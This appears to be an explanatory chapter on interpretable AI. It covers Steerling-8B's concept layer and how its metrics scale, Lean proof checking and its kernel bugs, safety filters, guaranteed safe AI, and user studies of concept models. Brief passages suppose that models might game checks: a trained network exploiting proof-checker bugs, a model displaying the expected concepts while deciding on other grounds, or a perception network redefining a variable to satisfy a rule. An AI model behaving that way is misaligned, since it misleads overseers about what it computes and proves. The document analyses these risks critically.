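Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, has tested how a hybrid changes as its network grows. It put the same layer of named concepts into models with about 10 million to 5 billion parameters, then trained one with 8 billion, called Steerling-8B. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models became easier to understand as they grew, but several of its results make that conclusion less certain.

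### Three parts that always add up

At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. It scores every word in its vocabulary by multiplying each number in the hidden state by a weight for that word and adding up the results. A higher score makes the word more likely. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model. It fills in blanked-out words in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right, but it scores words the same way.

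Guide Labs places its concept layer just before the scores. The layer splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from 33,732 labelled concepts, such as academic and commercial publishing. The second, u, comes from 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is what remains. Each concept has its own embedding (a list of numbers) and an activation between 0 and 1. The layer multiplies each embedding by its activation, then adds up the results separately for the labelled and discovered concepts to get k and u.

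If W_y is the list of weights for word y, the word's score splits in the same way:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

The sum is exact because the residual is defined as the score minus the concepts' contributions. Suppose the score for "publisher" is 8. If the labelled concepts contribute 1 and the discovered ones 6, the residual contributes 1. If a faulty layer produced random contributions of 3 and −2, the residual would contribute 7 and the sum would still be exact.

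The three parts add back up to the original hidden state, so anyone could delete the layer from the finished model without changing its predictions. If the layer makes those predictions depend on concepts, it does so through its effect on training. To edit a concept inside the layer, a person has to hold the residual at its old value, because recalculating it would cancel the edit.

### How training attaches the names

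People could not label enough text to train a language model, so Guide Labs automated the work. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with free-form phrases. The researchers grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, had a language model name each cluster (people later rated a sample of the names), and merged near-duplicates. A smaller network then labelled about 11 billion passages with the resulting concepts. Its labels are rough; an automatic judge gave them an average of 2.94 out of 5 on new passages, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

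Training minimizes the sum of four losses:

- The language loss penalizes wrong guesses for the blanked-out words.
- The concept loss penalizes labelled concepts whose activations don't match the passage's labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to supply whatever the correct labelled concepts leave out of the hidden state.
- The independence loss penalizes covariance between k and u, so that the two groups don't carry the same information.

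The labels apply to a whole passage, so the concept loss has to combine the activations at individual words. If a concept's activation at word t is k_t, the model's probability that the passage contains the concept is

1 − Π(1 − k_t), multiplied over the blanked-out words

An activation of 0.03 at each of 100 words gives a 95% probability that the concept appears somewhere in the passage. The network can therefore keep this loss low without learning where the concept appears.

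The researchers also fed correct labels into the model during training, which is called teacher forcing. At first they always replaced the predicted k with one computed from the labels, and later in pretraining they did so half the time. They did this to keep extra information out of the named values, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training. In a test on a smaller model, phasing the labels out completely during pretraining did not change language performance, but the match between concepts and their names stopped improving at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of reaching 3.7.

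Nobody supplies correct labels when the model is in use, so the researchers phased them out in mid-training, a final stage on 150 billion words and word pieces. This removed the main protection against leakage. The independence loss can't replace that protection, because it updates only the discovered concepts. If the variable named "sports" also encodes gender, this loss penalizes overlap between the discovered concepts and that information but leaves the information in "sports".

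The discovered concepts have a different weakness. To save memory, Guide Labs builds all 101,196 discovered-concept embeddings from the same 256 directions, so many different combinations of activations produce the same u. Because the four losses depend only on u, training does little to determine how credit is divided among individual discovered concepts. The weights of the duplicate programs in PoE-World had the same problem.

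The discovered concepts also get their names after training, from the words that each embedding boosts most. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode characters. Most discovered concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a combination of three coherence measures, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for labelled ones. However, a language model rated the two groups as similarly clear.

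### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues define an inherently interpretable model as one whose training makes its explanations meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How Steerling-8B tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | The concept layer feeds the word scores |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts how much an edit will change the output | Each concept adds a known amount to each score |
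| Validity | The edits resemble situations the model met in training | Training includes blanked-out words and, later, concept edits |
| Interpretation | Each description accurately says what its variable encodes | Labels and the concept loss |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | The reconstruction loss and an explicit residual |

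The first three conditions concern the numbers, and the last two their names. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a "sports" variable that also encodes gender could meet the first three and fail the fourth. This useful distinction matches the difference between the intervention and purity tests. But nativeness is weaker than the path test, because it allows a residual to carry information that bypasses the concepts. The definition also does not specify how large the share in the coverage condition must be, or whether discovered concepts should count towards it.

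### What the layer costs

The researchers trained four families of models, covering ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each family they chose four compute budgets and trained models of four to six sizes at each budget, using less text for larger models to stay within it. They fitted curves to the results to estimate how the best achievable language loss falls as compute C grows.

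In the left-to-right models, the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.060 without the concept layer and C^−0.070 with it. In the diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072. Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper curves to the layer holding back small models most, since it makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. If so, the steeper curves are weak evidence that models with the layer would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

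The paper concludes that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays constant with scale. The penalty shows no sign of growing within the range tested, but that range is narrower than the paper suggests. The paper describes three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets for the concept models run from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 31. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, 246 times the largest of those budgets.

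The best forecast from the small runs put Steerling-8B's loss at 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The model therefore gave the right word roughly 10% less probability than expected, which is a good forecast for a model so much larger than those in the small runs. But this comparison doesn't show how much the concept layer affects the loss. Measuring that would require a second 8B model trained on the same data without the layer, which the paper doesn't include.

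The benchmarks compare Steerling-8B with other developers' models. Before instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% for Llama 2 to 67.3% for OLMo 2. After instruction tuning, the gap was wider. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five other models averaged 45.4%. The concept layer may explain little of either gap, since the models also differ in data and compute.

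The drop in performance was much clearer when the researchers removed the residual and forced every prediction through the concepts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without the residual. On HellaSwag, a benchmark that tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a short passage, the version with the residual scored 36% and the version without it scored 31%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Its language loss was also worse throughout training. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual for this reason.

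An earlier Guide Labs study, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), describes a design that sends only k + u to the word scores, and reports that the design's benchmark results almost overlapped with those of ordinary models. It is unclear why the later test came out so much worse.

The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), adds that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the later test. The residual may give the network a direct route for learning while the concepts are still poor, and by the end of training the discovered concepts may duplicate most of what the residual carries.

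### Four measures of interpretability

The researchers tracked four metrics as the models grew. The first two are the concept loss and the independence loss, measured on new text. The third, concept contribution, is the share of the word scores that comes from the concept layer instead of the residual. For the fourth, known concept alignment, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well a labelled concept's name matches the words that its embedding boosts most.

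They fitted each metric twice, once using total compute and once using the number of parameters and the amount of training data as separate variables. R² is the share of the variation among the small models that a fit explains. The table gives the results for diffusion models, with the compute-only fit first in each pair.

| Metric | Better when | R² of the two fits | Forecasts for 8B | Actual 8B value |
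|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.65 / 0.89 | 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 0.75 / 0.94 | 2.16 / 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.50 / 0.88 | 0.915 / 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | Higher | 0.64 / 0.93 | 3.87 / 3.97 | 3.77 |

All four metrics improved with compute in both the left-to-right and the diffusion models. The concept and independence losses improved mainly with more parameters, and alignment mainly with more data. The alignment result is the most encouraging, because pretraining doesn't directly teach a concept's embedding to boost words that match its name. But Steerling-8B scored 3.77, slightly short of both forecasts.

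The concept loss is much less informative than its perfect forecasts suggest. It is an average over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. The labelling network assigned about eight concepts per passage in its own evaluation. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022, which also rounds to 0.002.

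Guide Labs' announcement gives better evidence that the model detects its concepts. It reports an AUC of 96.2%, a ranking measure on which chance is 50%. On the same kind of measure, Ismail and colleagues found that detection stayed flat across three model sizes. The two studies' results differ on whether detection improves with scale, but neither shows it getting worse.

None of the four metrics measures purity. The independence loss covers only overlap between the labelled and discovered groups, so a labelled concept could carry more information beyond its label as the model grows, even while all four metrics improve.

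### What "concept contribution" counts

Concept contribution is the metric that bears most directly on predictive load, and its definition is

(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The numerator adds together the contributions of labelled and discovered concepts. In the invented example, "publisher" got 1 from the labelled concepts, 6 from the discovered ones and 1 from the residual. The metric is therefore 7/8, or 0.875, although the labelled concepts supply only an eighth of the word's total score. Steerling-8B's average is almost the same, at 0.876.

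The published numbers are not enough to tell whether the real split looks like this. The text and tables of the paper and its appendices don't give the labelled share alone, and the text of the release announcement gives only a pooled figure of "over 84%". One experiment in the appendices shows that the discovered concepts matter. When the researchers switched only those concepts to the compact embeddings built from 256 directions, contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80.

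The reconstruction loss strongly pushes the discovered concepts to take over from the labelled ones, because it trains them to supply everything the labelled concepts leave out. If they did this perfectly, the residual would vanish and contribution would reach 1, however little the labelled concepts supplied.

The absolute values in the formula cause another problem. Suppose the labelled concepts add 6 to a word's score, the discovered ones subtract 6, and the residual adds 1. Contribution is 12/13, or 0.92, although the concepts cancel out and leave only the residual's 1 as the final score. The metric also counts any amount that a concept adds equally to every word's score, even though this doesn't change which word the model chooses.

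The two fits also imply different limits for the metric. For diffusion models, the compute-only curve approaches 1.0 with unlimited compute, while the better-fitting curve levels off at about 0.86. The residual eventually disappears on the first curve but keeps about a seventh of the total on the second.

### Problems that the small runs missed

The independence loss stayed low for the first two-thirds of Steerling-8B's pretraining, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7 in the final third, as the labelled and discovered concepts began to carry overlapping information. Madsen and colleagues blame two training schedules that reached their hardest settings at the same time. One blanked out most of the words in each passage, and the other supplied fewer correct values for the concepts. They had seen no such effect when they tested both schedules on smaller models.

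Mid-training reduced the loss from 1.91 to 1.55. The paper presents 1.55 as better than forecast, which is true of the compute-only forecast of 2.16. But the fit that uses parameters and data separately had predicted 0.62, so by that forecast the loss was two and a half times too high, and this was the fit that explained more of the variation among the small models. Instruction tuning then raised the loss to 2.86, which is worse than either forecast. (The paper's text calls this change a decrease, but its table shows the rise.)

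The heavy blanking also damaged the model's general knowledge. That schedule had seemed slightly better than the alternative in small tests, but in the full run the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Mid-training with lighter blanking more than recovered the loss. Both failures suggest that small runs may not reliably predict how a larger hybrid will behave.

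To steer the model towards a concept, the researchers add the concept's embedding to the hidden state in several of the network's later layers. The model had not been trained with such edits, and after pretraining, surprisingly, roughly a third of the concepts never became active however strongly the researchers steered. The paper links this failure to less frequent concepts.

For 72 random concepts, a language model scored the steered text from 0 to 2 on both the presence of the concept and the quality of the writing.

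| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the writing was worse. The improvement in mid-training came partly from four short phases in which the researchers added concept embeddings and trained the model to respond to them. One loss trained it to activate the right concept, and another trained it to choose words typical of that concept.

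This training makes the controls more useful, but it makes steering weaker evidence of how the model normally works, as with concept embedding models. A model can learn to respond when someone adds the embedding for publishing, even if that concept plays little part in its ordinary predictions about publishers. The added embedding can also change the word scores directly, because it becomes part of the hidden state whether or not the concept's activation rises.

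### Does the model only look interpretable?

Soon after the release, a sceptic raised this possibility in a post on the discussion site GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, and compared Guide Labs' method to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool that people use to inspect it. If training rewards activations that match the labels, the model might learn to display the expected concepts while its decisions depend on something else.

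The concept layer's arithmetic partly answers this objection, since a labelled concept that adds 4 to a word's score does account for 4 points of it. But the three parts always add up to the hidden state, so the arithmetic can't show that the network needed that concept to reach its answer. Removing the residual has only a small effect, which is better evidence that the predictions depend on the concepts, although this test again pools the labelled concepts with the discovered ones. To answer the sceptic, someone would have to remove the discovered concepts too and measure how well the model does with only the labelled ones.

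A second objection is that the network that computes the concepts remains opaque. Steerling-8B has 32 ordinary neural network layers before its concept layer. A user can see that `publishing` was active, but not how those layers activated it. Madsen and colleagues reply that inherent interpretability is a guarantee for specified kinds of explanation, "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". This is a reasonable limit, and it applies equally to the extractor in a concept bottleneck model. But it means an auditor can't rule out a hidden reason for activating a concept just by reading the concept layer.

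Guide Labs offers two other kinds of explanation that partly fill the gap. One estimates how much each word in the prompt mattered by comparing it with a blank, which the model can handle because it was trained on blanked-out text. The other searches the training data for passages similar to the output. The announcement describes this as tracing output to the data that "drove" it, but according to the paper, the search finds similarity, not causes.

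Because Guide Labs released the model's weights, outsiders can check these results. Morishige's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running the model on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work. This confirms that people can use the model outside the company, but it doesn't test the metrics. Anyone with the weights and a sample of text could calculate how much of the word scores comes from the labelled concepts, which would settle the largest open question about the 0.876 figure.

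### Smaller models with similar layers

Other researchers have built related language models, though Madsen and colleagues say these are much smaller and have far fewer concepts. In their survey, Gao and colleagues describe three designs that handle unnamed information differently.

CB-LLM is the closest to Steerling. It combines a concept bottleneck with an unnamed channel, and uses adversarial training to keep concept information out of that channel. One network tries to recover the concepts from the channel while the model learns to prevent it. This can be a stricter test than Steerling's independence loss, which uses covariance and so detects only linear relationships. For example, if a concept's value is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and the channel holds its square, their covariance is zero, but the channel still reveals whether the value is 0.

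Codebook Features replaces each hidden state with a combination of a few entries from a learned list. The entries have no labels, but people can look for a meaning in each one. The fixed list limits what the model can pass on, whereas Steerling's residual can take any value. Gao and colleagues note that the evidence comes from relatively small models and few tasks, so it is unknown whether the entries would stay readable at larger scale.

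Backpack models give each word in the vocabulary several fixed sense vectors. "Bank" might have one for money and another for rivers. To make a prediction, the model adds up the sense vectors of the words in the text, each multiplied by a weight that can't be negative. Nothing bypasses the sense vectors, so the design passes the path test that Steerling fails. However, a standard network still computes the weights, so a reader can see that the river sense of "bank" got most of the weight but not why it did.

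## Working systems in which the hand-written part checks answers

Steerling-8B's concepts, the river model's soil store and the car's `red_light` all get their values from a network, so training can change what those values mean. With a proof assistant, by contrast, a person or a network writes a mathematical proof, and a small hand-written program called the kernel checks every step. Most recent AI work with proof assistants uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code is correct.

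### Why training can't change the rules

A Lean user first writes a formal statement, such as "for all natural numbers a and b, a + b = b + a", in a language where every symbol has an exact definition. The proof is a longer text in the same language. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, accepts a step only if it follows one of a fixed set of rules. For example, a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A give a proof of B. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the general design as an untrusted search for proofs, checked by a tiny trusted base.

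A network can learn to write proofs by trial and error. It proposes a proof, the kernel accepts or rejects it, and training makes accepted proofs more likely. This changes the network's weights but never the kernel's code. A larger network may find proofs that a smaller one can't, but the kernel checks both networks' proofs against the same rules.

The car's stop rule was fixed too, but its network could satisfy the rule by changing what `red_light` stood for. A proving network supplies only the proof. In a theorem about prime numbers, for example, the definition of "prime" is fixed before the search begins, so the network can't make the theorem easier to prove by changing it.

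Names inside the proof have no such protection. A network could call an intermediate result `fast_algorithm` when it concerns something else, and the kernel would accept the same proof if every such name were replaced with a code like McDermott's G0034. Few people will look at those names. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but people need to read only the theorem, which fits on one line, and the list of assumptions. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no gaps. The part people have to understand therefore stays short, however much of the work the network does.

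### From AlphaProof to the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was an early success for this division of labour. It searched for Lean proofs of competition problems, and in 2024 it helped reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean* recounts. A network had translated its practice problems into Lean, but people translated the Olympiad problems by hand. Errors in the Olympiad translations mattered more, because a proof of a mistranslated problem would earn no points, while AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated practice problem.

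By 2026, AI models were finding proofs at the frontier of research. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

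Lance Fortnow gives the bound for OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the time is

2^O(n × log log n / √log n)

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, and that researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. In a 2^o(n) running time, the exponent is n multiplied by a fraction that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any constant c > 0. Both companies also produced Lean proofs.

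### Mistakes in the checker

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The kernel accepted the invalid proof because it did not check one part of an unusual kind of definition. According to the Lean team's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but it had an unrelated bug that the proof also happened to exploit.

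The developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Lean's release notes for August 2026 list several more fixes. One is for another bug that could get past comparator, a tool for checking untrusted proofs, unless the user also ran an external checker.

Training that rewards accepted proofs would reward a network as much for exploiting such a bug as for finding a real proof. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, since the answer passes for the wrong reason, but the bug is much easier to fix. Developers can correct the kernel and run every old proof through it again, whereas correcting a learned `red_light` takes new labels or a new training run, and the result may still be wrong.

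Independent checkers help because they seldom share a mistake, though they can if one reuses part of another's design. Another checker, lean4lean, also had the Collatz bug because that part of its design came from the original kernel. The public Lean Kernel Arena runs the available checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them mainly by how few invalid proofs they accept.

Some false proofs succeed by adding an assumption. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Trail of Bits describes a string operation that gave an empty result under Lean's logical definition and a non-empty one in compiled code. The two results contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's kernel had no bug here. The proof required readers to trust the compiler too, and this assumption appeared as a fourth entry in its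 list of axioms, beside the three standard ones.

### What the theorem actually says

A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) suggested that a wrongly written statement is a likelier failure than a bug in Lean. The error could be as small as one word. A correct statement that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false says that for *every* c above zero, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large. If the author wrote "for *some* c" instead, an algorithm that tries every assignment of the variables would satisfy the statement, because it takes fewer than 2^(2n) steps. The kernel would accept the proof, which would be correct but would only establish a known result.

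The formal definition of a "step" also needs care, because if a machine could do unlimited work in one step, exhaustive search would again be fast. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow explains why such definitions are laborious. A proof he admires depends on a computer being able to combine a few strings of bits quickly. This is so obvious that he didn't mention it when he first presented the proof, but proving it in Lean for a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, is very complicated.

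The two companies' Lean proofs stated running time for a theoretical machine, while their papers stated it for a model of an ordinary computer. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, reported in November machine-checked proofs connecting the two models, although some of the connecting steps were still in prose. OpenAI's Lean proof also had a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis because the fraction containing this term also shrinks to zero.

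People still had to establish that the formal statements meant what the papers said. Anthropic acknowledges in its notes on its proof, quoted by Novaknown, that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says." The company kept the file short so that a reader could check this, but at first only AI models had compared the Lean proof with the paper. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. Novaknown names no person who had made that comparison for OpenAI, but Stefan Szeider had checked OpenAI's statement by the day after the announcement. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he found that it correctly stated the intended result, with the weaker bound.

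Szeider also found that a correct statement can mislead. He worked out from OpenAI's paper that even the faster version of its algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. "Subexponential" accurately describes the algorithm's running time, but it doesn't mean the algorithm is faster in practice.

Checking a statement takes far less work than checking a proof. For an earlier set of ten results from OpenAI, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages of argument. But the reader has to know both the mathematics and Lean and follow the definitions behind each statement.

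### How often translations go wrong

In 2022, Wu and colleagues reported in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* that a language model perfectly translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems from ordinary mathematical language into the formal language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. By 2025, researchers were reporting success rates as high as 97%.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) tested whether systems could read problems in English, translate them into Lean and prove them. It used miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, and gave credit only if the proof matched the English. Earlier papers had reported 97% for translation and 69% for proof. If errors in the two stages were independent, about 67% of the problems should have been solved, but the best combination solved about 36%.

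Errors in the benchmark caused much of the shortfall. In more than half of the problems, the Lean statement differed from the English one it was supposed to match. Some of the Lean versions were easier, so a prover could score well without being able to solve the English problems. After the researchers corrected the statements, the best result rose to 70%. These models are older than the ones that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the rates are probably out of date. The benchmark's errors remain a warning, though, because many researchers had used those statements as the standard of correctness for years.

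### Filters for machines that act in the world

Engineers also divide the work this way in physical systems. A rule layer forces a network's output to satisfy a written constraint, and a safety filter replaces a proposed action with a safe one when the original would break a rule. The learned part can be any size because the filter determines the final action.

Suppose a network drives a car at 20 metres per second, and the brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. Stopping takes v²/(2a) = 400/16, or 25 metres. A filter that brakes fully once the variable `distance` falls to 25 can guarantee that the car stops by the time `distance` reaches zero, whatever the network outputs.

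That guarantee covers only the variable `distance`, which a second network may compute from camera images. If a pedestrian is 22 metres away when `distance` is 25, the filter works as proved and the car still hits her at about 7 metres per second. The Lean kernel doesn't have this weakness because its input is the text of the theorem and the proof, so it doesn't have to recognise anything in an image.

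If the engineers know that the network never overestimates a distance by more than 3 metres, they can make the filter brake at an estimated 28 metres, which guarantees that the car starts braking by the time the pedestrian is 25 metres away. But the 3-metre limit comes from testing. To be 95% confident that larger errors occur in fewer than 1 encounter in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 test encounters with no larger error, and the tests would have to resemble the encounters the car meets in use. Increasing the margin doesn't help if the network doesn't detect the pedestrian at all.

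What `distance` means also depends on how the engineers train the perception network. If they train it on measured distances, the filter's rule doesn't affect that meaning. If they train it through the filter, rewarding only correct braking, the network can output any value above 28 when the road is clear enough and any value below 28 when it isn't. This freedom, which also produced the shortcuts in the driving example, could let `distance` become a two-valued brake signal.

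### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach to powerful AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their design, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be only an upper limit on the probability of harm.

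For the braking car, the world model includes the braking rate and the 3-metre limit on perception errors. The specification is that the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian, so the verifier checks that the 25-metre stopping distance plus the 3-metre error is no more than the 28 metres at which the filter brakes. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, so it would need 100 metres to stop. If the filter braked 28 metres from a pedestrian, the car would hit her at about 17 metres per second. The proof would still be valid, because it assumed a road where the brakes work well.

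A more cautious world model could allow for any braking rate from 2 to 8. The proof would then cover ice, but the filter would have to brake at 103 metres even on a dry road, making the car nearly useless in a city. Engineers could reduce this problem by having the car measure the road's grip, but it would then rely on another sensor.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that for the most serious threats, nobody has a world model good enough to support strong proofs. A short equation describes braking, but predicting what a new molecule will do in a human body requires biology that nobody has fully written down and measurements that nobody can make. A learned world model might predict such effects better, but its variables would need the same checks as those of any other hybrid.

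The specification is just as hard to write for some tasks. "Stop before the pedestrian" is a condition on one distance, but "Do not harm anyone" would need a definition of harm that covers lost jobs, bad advice and injuries years later. If the definition left one of these out, a powerful system could cause that harm and still have a valid proof of safety. If a plan that caused the harm also served the system's goal, a stronger planner would be more likely to find it.

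These objections are weaker in a narrow domain whose equations engineers already trust. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the proposal in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as the programme's founding director. Proposed uses included balancing electricity grids. The laws governing current in a grid are well established, and operators already write limits on voltage and frequency as numbers. A verifier would still depend on meter readings and demand forecasts, but an engineer can compare yesterday's forecast with what the meters recorded.

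## Studies of people who use models with named parts

People who use a concept model usually have to judge its named parts by eye rather than by measurement. Researchers have tested whether those parts help people predict the model's output, correct it and notice when it is wrong.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports randomized experiments with 3,800 people. The models all worked identically, but the researchers varied how many inputs people saw and whether they could see how the model combined them. People who could see how a model combined a few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Seeing how the model worked also made people worse at noticing and correcting its sizable mistakes, which the researchers suspected was due to information overload.

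Concept-based explanations may offer only a small benefit even for prediction. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, recruited 125 people online. People correctly predicted an image model's output 64.8% of the time with explanations made of eight concepts and 60.0% of the time with example images. Scores varied between people by about 24 points with concepts and 30 points with example images.

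Concept models do offer one check that the 2018 experiments lacked, because a person can compare each concept's value with the image.

### Sorting emails and sparrows with six concepts

The largest test of that check is in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), which reports two studies with 705 people in total. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model got right, and nobody was told whether their answers were correct.

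The researchers divided people into four groups. The first worked unaided, and the second saw only the model's answer. The third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, such as `striped chest` for the birds or `time pressure` for the emails. The fourth could also click on a concept to switch it on or off and see whether the answer changed. The odds ratios compare each aided group's odds of being right with the unaided group's.

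| Support | Emails: accuracy | Emails: odds ratio | Birds: accuracy | Birds: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | – | 73% | – |
| Answer only | 81% | 1.44 | 79% | 1.42 |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 1.75 | 82% | 1.85 |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 1.65 | 83% | 1.98 |

In the email study, all three groups that had help from the model were more accurate than the unaided group. In the bird study, only the two groups that saw concepts were more accurate than the unaided group by a statistically significant margin. But in both studies, neither of these two groups was significantly more accurate than the group that saw only the model's answer. The model alone would have scored 80%, and people working with it scored at most about three points higher.

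Concepts helped people catch the model's mistakes on emails. When the model was wrong, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. Concepts showed no such benefit on birds. When the model was wrong about a bird, people with editable concepts were right 60% of the time, and the published averages imply about 69% for people without help and 50% for people with fixed concepts. These differences were not statistically significant. Fixed concepts clearly helped on birds the model had classified correctly, where people were right 90% of the time, compared with 74% without help.

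About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy on birds rose to 86%, significantly above the answer-only group's 79%. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to people resisting the model's mistakes better, with accuracy rising from 60% to 65% when the model was wrong. But the model was right four times as often as it was wrong, so the smaller rise when it was right, from 89% to 91%, contributed more to the total.

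Excluding people who didn't click also breaks the random assignment, since those who click may be more motivated. Bogani and colleagues think this can't fully explain the result, because the same exclusion brought no comparable gain on emails. But in their supplementary tables, the odds ratio rises in both studies, from 1.65 to 2.04 on emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 on birds, so motivation could account for a good part of the result.

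They conclude that concept models help most when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use the controls. This is plausible, but the bird task was less familiar and also had clearer concepts, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

### Did people change the right concepts?

People changed 33% of the wrong concept values on birds and 5% of the right ones. On emails, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones. Because most concept values are usually right to begin with, these changes can add more errors than they remove. For example, if an email model got 10 of 100 concept values wrong, people changing values at these rates would fix about two of them and make about eight of the 90 right ones wrong.

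If people kept every change, their edits would reduce errors only if the extractor was wrong more than 29% of the time on emails, or 13% on birds. The published test results imply that it was wrong about 10% of the time on emails and 38% on birds. This may help explain why people were more accurate on birds when they edited a concept (88% against 79%) but not on emails (82% against 83%). The calculation is rough because people could undo a change after seeing its effect, and because the researchers hand-picked the items.

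Another problem was that the researchers had reworded several concepts to make them clearer, but some of the new names meant something else. The extractor had learned `brown crown` from the dataset's labels, while participants saw `crested head`, with a definition describing a small tuft of feathers. A participant who correctly saw no tuft and switched off `crested head` was therefore editing a variable for the colour of the bird's head, which could make the prediction worse. Similarly, `buff nape`, a colour on the back of the neck, became `warm-coloured eyebrow`.

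Given the dataset's own concept labels, the inference layer classified the species of all 59 test birds correctly. Correct edits could therefore have fixed the model's mistakes, but even the people who used the controls were right on only 65% of them. The misleading names may partly explain this.

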